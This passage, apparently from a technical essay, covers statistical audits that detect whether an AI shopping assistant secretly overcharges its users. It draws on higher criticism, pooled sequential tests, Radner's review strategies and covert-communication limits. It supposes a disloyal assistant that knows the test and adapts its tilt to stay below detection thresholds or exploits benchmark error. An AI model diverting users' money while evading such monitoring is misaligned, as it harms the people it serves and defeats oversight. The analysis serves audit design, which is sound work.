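Zhou and colleagues' adaptive search needs no fixed list, but they warn that passing such an audit does not by itself show that a system treats every group well. They prove that passing shows this, in the limit of unlimited testing, only if the search would eventually settle on a badly treated group whenever a large enough one exists. The audit's results also can't be used to estimate the average tilt, because the auditor deliberately examines the most suspicious cases.

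### When nobody can name the group

If more users have had a bad year than chance would explain, the pooled records can show that the assistant is tilted against some of them, even if those users have nothing in common that the analyst can observe.

The idea goes back to the statistician John Tukey. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells his story of a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is surprising, and called this *higher criticism*.

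Donoho and Jin extended the idea from the 5% level to every level α up to some maximum, often 50%. The test calculates

√N × (share of results significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

for each level and takes the largest value. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether to look for many mildly bad years or a few terrible ones.

In their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), Donoho and Jin simulated a million test results, with one in 1,000 shifted upwards by two standard errors. This example is about the right size for the shopping assistant. For users with one year of records, it corresponds to overcharging 1,000 people out of a million by $2.31 per purchase. Higher criticism scores from 100 simulations with the shifted results were clearly separated from those from 100 simulations without them.

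Luck alone would make about 483 users overpay by more than $3.81 on average, which is 3.3 standard errors, and that count has a standard deviation of 22. The tilt adds about 96 users, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. Higher criticism checks many such thresholds, so it needs a higher cut-off than a single test. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, the 5% cut-off was about 3.3 standard deviations for a version that ignores P values below 1/N, and it barely rose with the number of tests.

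Simpler tests detect this tilt less often. The pooled average would detect it 64% of the time if the benchmark were perfect. Testing each user separately with a Bonferroni correction would produce an alarm just under 40% of the time.

No test can find every concentrated tilt. Write the number of affected users as N^(1−b), so that b = 1/2 means √N users and a larger b means fewer. If their results shift by μ standard errors, the *detection boundary* is

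μ = √(2c × ln N)

where c = b − 1/2 for b up to 3/4, and c = (1 − √(1 − b))² for larger b. As N grows, the best test's error rates fall to zero above the boundary, while below it every test becomes useless. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Ingster derived this boundary first and Jin found it independently. The best test requires knowing how many users are affected and by how much. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing either.

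The next table converts the boundary into dollars for a million users with one year of records each.

| Users affected | Tilt at the detection boundary | Tilt at the boundary for separate tests with a Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1.79 | $2.17 |
| 100 | $2.48 | $2.57 |
| 10 | $3.59 | $3.59 |

Higher criticism has an advantage when a few hundred users are affected, but not when only ten are. These figures describe the limit for very large pools, so reliable detection with a million users takes a larger tilt than these.

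One year of pooled data is far from enough to detect a 50-cent tilt against 1,000 unidentified users. The pooled average is expected to be only 0.43 standard errors above zero, and higher criticism does no better. If the analyst knew which 1,000 users to examine, their average would be about 13.7 standard errors above zero. A good guess about which users the assistant overcharges would therefore help far more than a better test.

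Higher criticism also depends on accurate P values for rare results. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, one purchase in 1,000 went wrong and cost $1,000. One such accident raises a user's yearly average by $3.33, or 2.9 of the usual standard errors. About a quarter of users have at least one a year, so an analyst who assumed a bell curve would wrongly conclude that the assistant was overcharging a large group of people.

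Shared noise can cause similar errors. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. They first rescaled the results to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, to allow for unexplained variation across genes. They got a P value of about 0.00005 when they assumed a bell curve, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the data to see what chance would produce. An analyst could rescale users' results in the same way, but this would also remove any tilt that affects everyone equally.

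### Testing many records as they grow

Anytime-valid tests let users keep betting against the assistant and combine their wealth as the records grow. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* compares four ways to do this for k streams of data, where a stream could be one user's record. The table shows the main terms in the upper bounds on the average wait when there are many streams and the false alarm rate α is very low.

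| Test | Condition for an alarm | One tilted stream | All streams tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Largest wealth reaches k/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | Average wealth reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | Product of all wealths reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | Half the average plus half the product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

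Multiplying wealth across streams works well when every stream is tilted, but if only one is, losses on the others can cancel its gains. The balanced test puts half the starting money on each approach, so it does nearly as well as the better one in either case.

The simulations support this. With 250 streams, of which only a few were tilted, the product test still hadn't raised an alarm after 1,000 rounds, while the balanced test was about as fast as the Bonferroni and average tests. With 30% of streams tilted, all four tests took about the same time. With 75% tilted, the product and balanced tests finished within about 50 rounds, ahead of the other two.

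The full bound for the product test also includes the term (1/Δ²) × ln(1/Δ²), where Δ is the average deviation in each stream. This term doesn't shrink as streams are added, so the bounds do not prove that 1,000 tilted streams reveal a tilt 1,000 times as fast as one. The term reflects the time it takes to learn how much to bet on each stream. Users who agree on a bet size beforehand can avoid this delay.

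The product test also requires users' outcomes to be independent of one another. Suppose 1,000 users of a loyal assistant bet on a 50-cent tilt, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.01. After each user makes one purchase, the product of their wealth has about a 10% chance of exceeding $20, double the intended false alarm rate of 5%. If they keep buying and a new shock affects all of them in every round, a false alarm becomes more likely than not. Using a same-day benchmark reduces this problem, and averaging the users' wealth instead of multiplying it avoids the problem.

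When the tilt affects an intermediate number of streams, the balanced test is generally not the fastest. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) develops a test that combines bets on every possible set of affected streams. For three streams with likelihood ratios x, y and z, it uses a weighted sum of x + y + z, xy + xz + yz and xyz. If l independent streams are tilted, the logarithm of this sum eventually grows l times as fast as with one tilted stream. Dubey and Huo prove that no valid test can do better as the false alarm rate approaches zero.

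At ordinary false alarm rates, not knowing which streams are tilted can still cause a long delay. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten users out of 100, so a test that spreads its starting dollar over all these sets can put very little on the correct one. Sets that overlap with the correct one also gain, which recovers part of the loss. Dubey and Huo tested their method in simulated medical trials covering several diseases at once. Across 41 scenarios, it needed a median of 31% fewer patient results than Bonferroni tests run at planned intervals to identify a first disease that responded to treatment.

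Pooling can show that the assistant is tilted against someone without showing whom. Dubey and Huo prove that, when streams are independent, the chance of detecting a tilt in one particular stream by a given deadline can't exceed the power of the best test on that stream alone. A user with one year of records therefore has at most an 11% chance of proving a 50-cent tilt against them personally, however many other people join the pool. The other users could help by supplying a better benchmark, but the theorem assumes that the benchmark is already known.

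### Differences too small to matter

A year of records from a million users contains 300 million purchases, and the standard error of their average is about 0.12 cents. If the average overpayment is 1.2 cents, it is ten standard errors above zero and the P value is tiny. But the tilt would cost each user only $3.60 a year, and a small error in the benchmark could explain the entire overpayment.

An audit should therefore report the size of the tilt with an interval that accounts for plausible benchmark error. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 1.4 cents. If the benchmark could be wrong by 10 cents in either direction, the interval widens to −9 to 11 cents, which is compatible with loyalty. An estimate of 50 cents from the same pool would have an interval of about 40 to 60 cents, or $120 to $180 per user per year.

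The auditor can also decide beforehand which tilts are too small to act on. Ignoring tilts of up to 10 cents, on top of allowing for a 10-cent benchmark error, raises the number of purchases needed to detect a 50-cent tilt from about 27,500 to 61,800. Once a same-day comparison removes the shared noise, a million users can make that many purchases in under two hours.

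## How much a delegate that knows the test can divert

The sample-size formula gives the number of decisions needed to detect a tilt of a given size. Solving it for the size of the tilt instead gives how much a delegate could divert before a record of a given length would probably reveal it. This amount matters if whoever profits from the tilt knows about the test and keeps the tilt small enough to pass.

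### The most that a test can miss

The average overpayment over n decisions has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the tilt is exactly one standard error. The cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, so the assistant fails the test only if bad luck adds at least another 0.645, which happens 26% of the time. Over the whole record, this tilt costs the user

n × σ/√n = σ√n

For a year of 300 purchases, that is $1.15 per purchase, or $346 in total. The table gives the chance of detecting other losses.

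| Loss to one user over a year | Tilt in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| $126 | 0.36 | 10% |
| $346 | 1.00 | 26% |
| $570 | 1.64 | 50% |
| $861 | 2.49 | 80% |
| $1,376 | 3.97 | 99% |

Over a longer record, a delegate can cause a larger total loss at the same risk of detection, but a smaller loss per purchase. Over ten years, the loss with a 26% chance of detection is $1,095, or $110 a year.

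A better test would not lower these figures much. If the noise is normally distributed and the tilt is one standard error, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 62%.

So far the tilt has been constant throughout the year. An assistant that knew the cut-off and could see the record growing might vary the tilt, but the loss is limited whatever pattern it chooses. The user flags the assistant if the year's total overpayment exceeds $570, so a record passes only if the diverted money plus the overpayment due to chance is at most $570. If chance alone would have saved the user $200, the assistant can divert at most $770. If chance alone would have cost the user $600, the assistant fails whatever it does. Averaged over all possible luck, the most it can divert in records that pass is $577, or 1.67σ√n.

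The corresponding maximum for a constant tilt of any size is 0.84σ√n, or $290. A delegate that knows the test and watches the record can therefore roughly double the undetected loss, but the loss still grows only with the square root of the number of decisions.

### How pooling lowers the limit

Suppose m users each make n purchases and test their own records separately. Each can lose σ√n with a 26% chance of detecting it, so together they can lose mσ√n. If they pool their records and run one test on all mn purchases, the same formula gives σ√(mn). Dividing the first total by the second gives

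mσ√n / σ√(mn) = √m

Pooling cuts the loss that can go undetected by a factor of √m.

| Users, with one year each | Total loss if tested separately | Total loss if pooled | Pooled loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $346 | $346 | $346 |
| 100 | $34,600 | $3,460 | $34.60 |
| 10,000 | $3.46 million | $34,600 | $3.46 |
| 1,000,000 | $346 million | $346,000 | $0.35 |

The 50-cent tilt costs a million users $150 million a year. That is less than half of what separate tests would probably miss, but 433 times what a pooled test would probably miss.

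The limit for separate tests applies only if nobody compares the results. With a tilt of $1.15 per purchase, about 260,000 of the million users would flag the assistant, compared with 50,000 if it were loyal. Counting the flags is a form of pooling, and anyone who did it would notice the difference.

The pooled limit applies to the total loss, however unevenly the delegate spreads it, so pooling protects the group better than it protects any one member. The $346,000 could be 35 cents from every user or $346 from each of 1,000 users.

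These figures assume that users' luck is independent and that the benchmark is right. They also assume a single test, although a user can keep checking and respond to a bad result. A delegate with something to lose may have reason to divert less than the amount the test would miss.

### Reviews and penalties

Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) studies how a principal could use a simple test to keep an agent honest over a long relationship. In the basic model, the agent chooses how hard to work in each period. More effort makes success more likely, but the principal sees only whether the agent succeeded. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work, while pay that depends on success makes a cautious agent bear the cost of bad luck. In a single period, both typically end up worse off than if the principal could observe effort.

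If the relationship continues, the principal can use what Radner calls a *review strategy*:

1. The principal pays a fixed wage for R periods, whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes. If a loyal agent succeeds with probability p, the agent passes with at least Rp − B successes, where B is a margin for bad luck.
3. If the agent passes, a new review begins. If not, both parties fall back on the less efficient short-term arrangement for M periods, and then a new review begins.

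Radner sets the margin in proportion to R^ρ, where ρ is between 1/2 and 1. Keeping ρ above 1/2 protects loyal agents. The number of successes has a standard deviation of √(Rp(1 − p)), so a margin proportional to √R is always the same number of standard deviations, and loyal agents would fail the same share of reviews however long the reviews were. If they failed 5% of reviews and each penalty lasted as long as a review, they would spend about 5% of their time in penalty phases. When ρ is above 1/2, failure becomes increasingly rare as R grows. Radner proves this with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of failure by Rp(1 − p)/B², a quantity that then shrinks towards zero.

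The upper limit on ρ protects the principal. An agent that passes can fall short of the expected number of successes by at most B, or B/R per period. If B grew in proportion to R, the agent could shirk by the same amount per period forever. With ρ below 1, the maximum shortfall per period shrinks as reviews get longer.

Radner extends the result from success and failure to any outcomes within fixed bounds, so a user could apply it to costs. Suppose the user of the shopping assistant allows a total overpayment of $20 × R^(2/3) in each review.

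| Purchases per review | Standard deviation of the total | Margin | Chance that a loyal assistant fails | Margin per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $346 | $896 | 1 in 200 | $2.99 |
| 3,000 | $1,095 | $4,160 | 1 in 14,000 | $1.39 |
| 30,000 | $3,464 | $19,300 | 1 in 80 million | $0.64 |

Such a lenient test takes much longer to catch a small tilt. The total diverted by a tilt of 50 cents per purchase does not reach the test's margin until the review covers 64,000 purchases, when both are $32,000. The usual test needs only 9,900 purchases to detect the same tilt with 80% power, but it would also penalise one loyal assistant in 20 at every review.

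An agent that fails a review may have caused the principal a loss far larger than the margin, so the penalty has to make failing unattractive. Radner makes the penalty's length proportional to R, so that it grows with what an agent could gain by shirking for a whole review.

The penalty works only if the agent cares enough about the future. Radner proves that the parties can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome if reviews are long enough and both parties are patient enough. Long reviews make the test more accurate, but they also delay the penalty. If a user needed 33 years of purchases to review an assistant, a developer that discounted the future at 10% a year would treat a $100 penalty at the end as a cost of about $4 today. Pooling would also shorten this delay, because 33 users could complete the same review in one year.

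The arrangement needs no binding contract. The principal is also tempted to stop paying the agreed wage once the agent has done well, because the agent may then slacken. In Radner's model, the agent responds to a missed payment by working only for short-term gain for a while, and this threat leads a patient principal to keep the agreement.

### Coasting and giving up

Radner points out that the agent has no reason to work once it has met its quota. Suppose a loyal agent succeeds 90% of the time, a review lasts 100 periods, and the agent needs 80 successes to pass. If it reaches 80 by period 88, it can stop working for the last 12. An agent with only 60 successes after 81 periods cannot pass even if it succeeds in all of the remaining 19, so it has no reason to work either.

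Radner suggested rewarding the agent for successes beyond the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls. He expected these changes to help but did not know whether they would give the best possible result. His analysis assumes that conditions in each period are independent of those in other periods, so it would not generally hold if the agent learned something at the start that kept affecting results, such as a lasting fall in one seller's prices.

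Another way to discourage coasting is to keep the running score secret. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, asked how much the parties could gain from this secrecy. They compared relationships in which everyone sees each result with ones in which only the principal or a mediator sees it. For each, they measured how quickly *inefficiency*, the gap between the best equilibrium and the ideal outcome, shrinks as the parties become more patient.

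Suppose the parties discount each period by a fraction r, so a smaller r means more patience. If they choose from a finite list of actions, inefficiency is roughly proportional to √r when everyone sees the results. If they can vary their actions continuously and the limit on their joint payoffs is a smooth curve, it is proportional to r. Dividing r by 100 therefore cuts inefficiency to about a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

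Withholding feedback improves on this by at most a factor of order √(ln(1/r)) in the first case and by at most a constant factor in the second. For 300 decisions a year and a discount rate of 10% a year, r is about 0.0003 and √(ln(1/r)) is 2.8. Lowering the discount rate to 0.1% a year raises √(ln(1/r)) to only 3.6. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they show how slowly the possible advantage grows as the discount rate falls, rather than how large it is.

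The square root in the first case comes from the standard deviation of a total, as in the limit on undetected loss. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that a good review covers about 1/r periods. The total number of successes then varies so much that any one result has only a small chance, of order √r, of deciding whether the agent passes. To make each result matter, the principal has to threaten a large penalty, which loyal agents sometimes suffer through bad luck.

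If this result carried over to a pool of m users, decisions would come m times as often and r would be m times smaller. Inefficiency in the first case would then fall by a factor of about √m, as the undetected loss does.

The finding that secrecy gains little applies when the parties are patient and the results let observers tell one party's misconduct from another's. Sugaya and Wolitzky had found large gains from secrecy in some relationships with less patient parties, so an impatient delegate might respond much more strongly to a hidden score.

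### Anytime and batch tests

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, replaced Radner's count of successes with formal tests. In their model, the parties agree to choose among several actions with fixed probabilities, and each party sees only the others' actions. An assistant might agree, for example, to divide its purchases evenly between two equally good sellers. If a test finds that someone's choices do not match the agreement, everyone switches permanently to a less cooperative arrangement. *Test-then-Punish* compares this approach to anti-doping programmes, which check whether an athlete's biological measurements over time are consistent with natural variation.

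Capitaine and colleagues' first version uses an anytime-valid test, so the chance that loyal parties are ever punished stays below a chosen limit. They prove that it deters *stationary* deviations, in which a party uses the same wrong probabilities in every round. The proof does not cover a party that changes its behaviour over time, and a long loyal record could delay detection of the change.

They also prove an upper bound on the average time to detect a stationary deviation of size ε. For a 60–40 split instead of an even one, ε is 0.1. As ε shrinks, the bound grows as 1/ε⁵, much faster than 1/ε². The bound guarantees eventual detection, but it is too loose to work out how many decisions a test needs.

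Deviations smaller than the chosen ε may go undetected, but a party gains at most ε per round from them when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This limit is reassuring in a game between a few players, but less so for an assistant with a million users, because a tiny gain per decision can add up to millions of dollars.

The second version divides the rounds into batches of fixed length and tests each batch separately. It deters any pattern of deviation, including one that changes over time, because good behaviour in earlier batches does not affect the current test. The remaining gain from deviating is small if the batches are long enough for an accurate test and the parties are patient enough. A party could still take its most profitable actions early in each batch, but patient parties benefit little from taking them sooner.

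The batch version drops the overall limit on false punishments. If each batch lasted a year and had a 5% false alarm rate, 40% of loyal delegates would be punished within ten years. Because the punishment is permanent, an error does more harm than in Radner's scheme, where the penalty ends and a new review begins. Longer batches make false alarms rarer but give a disloyal delegate more time before the next test.

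Starting afresh with each batch also raises the limit on undetected loss. A user who tests each of ten years separately can lose $346 a year, or about $3,460 in total, with a 26% chance of detection in each year. With one test on all ten years, the total loss that has a 26% chance of detection is $1,095. The first total is √10 times the second, because splitting one person's record has the same effect as failing to pool the records of ten people. A user must therefore choose between a test that accumulates evidence of a small, steady tilt and one that responds quickly to a new tilt, or divide the permitted false alarms between the two.

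### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers have found a similar limit on hidden messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender who transmits to a receiver while a warden tries to detect the transmission. The receiver and the warden both hear the signal through random noise. The sender can make the signal weaker to hide it, but it then carries less information.

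There is a proof that a sender can reliably hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a channel watched by a warden. If the message grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden can detect it almost without error or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. With 100 times as many uses, the sender can hide only ten times as many bits.

The proof follows almost the same steps as the argument for the inverse-square law. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the signal adds power P, so that the warden's readings have variance σ² + P. For a weak signal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between readings with and without it is about P²/(4σ⁴) per reading. Over n readings, Pinsker's inequality gives

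false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − (P/(2σ²)) × √(n/2)

To keep the right-hand side close to 1, P must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. At low power, the bits per use are roughly proportional to P, so n uses carry a total proportional to n/√n, or √n. Replacing the signal's power with the tilt and the bits with dollars gives the limit on undetected loss. In both cases the square root arises because the divergence grows with the square of a small change.

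Bash and colleagues show that the warden can enforce the limit just by measuring the average power of the readings, much as the average overpayment is enough for the user. But the warden has to know how strong the noise is. If the noise might be 5% stronger than expected, a signal with 5% of the noise's power could pass for ordinary noise however long the warden listened. The sender would not have to weaken the signal as n grew, so the hidden message could grow in proportion to n.

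*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the law that makes this condition explicit. The warden first estimates and subtracts any public signals, then tests what remains. Random errors in the subtraction add to the noise, and the number of bits the sender can hide is proportional to the variance of that noise. The total still grows only as √n, provided the warden knows this variance. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the variance from their result, and cite earlier work in which jamming or uncertainty about the channel allowed the hidden message to grow in proportion to n.

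An unknown error in the average benchmark can likewise hide a loss to the user that is proportional to n. A benchmark that may be 10 cents too high could hide $30 million a year in losses across a million users, about 87 times the $346,000 that chance could hide in the pooled test. At that scale, improving the benchmark would reduce the possible hidden loss far more than adding records.

The warden's uncertainty about noise corresponds to the user's uncertainty about the fair price, not about σ, which the user can estimate well enough from a long record. A hidden signal raises the power of the warden's readings, so to detect it the warden has to know what the power would have been without the signal. Similarly, a tilt raises the user's average cost, so to detect it the user has to know what the average would have been without the tilt.

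The analogy is also inexact because a hidden signal need not change the average reading. It resembles the earlier hidden schedule of extra costs and savings that cancel out, which changes only the variance. A tilt must change the average, because that change is the user's loss.

The two problems also differ in whether anyone has to read the signal. In the result by Bash and colleagues, the receiver uses a secret shared with the sender to pick the message out of the noise, and the receiver's own noise limits how much gets through. A seller that benefits from a tilt needs no shared secret and has nothing to decode, because it receives the money as soon as the assistant makes the purchase.
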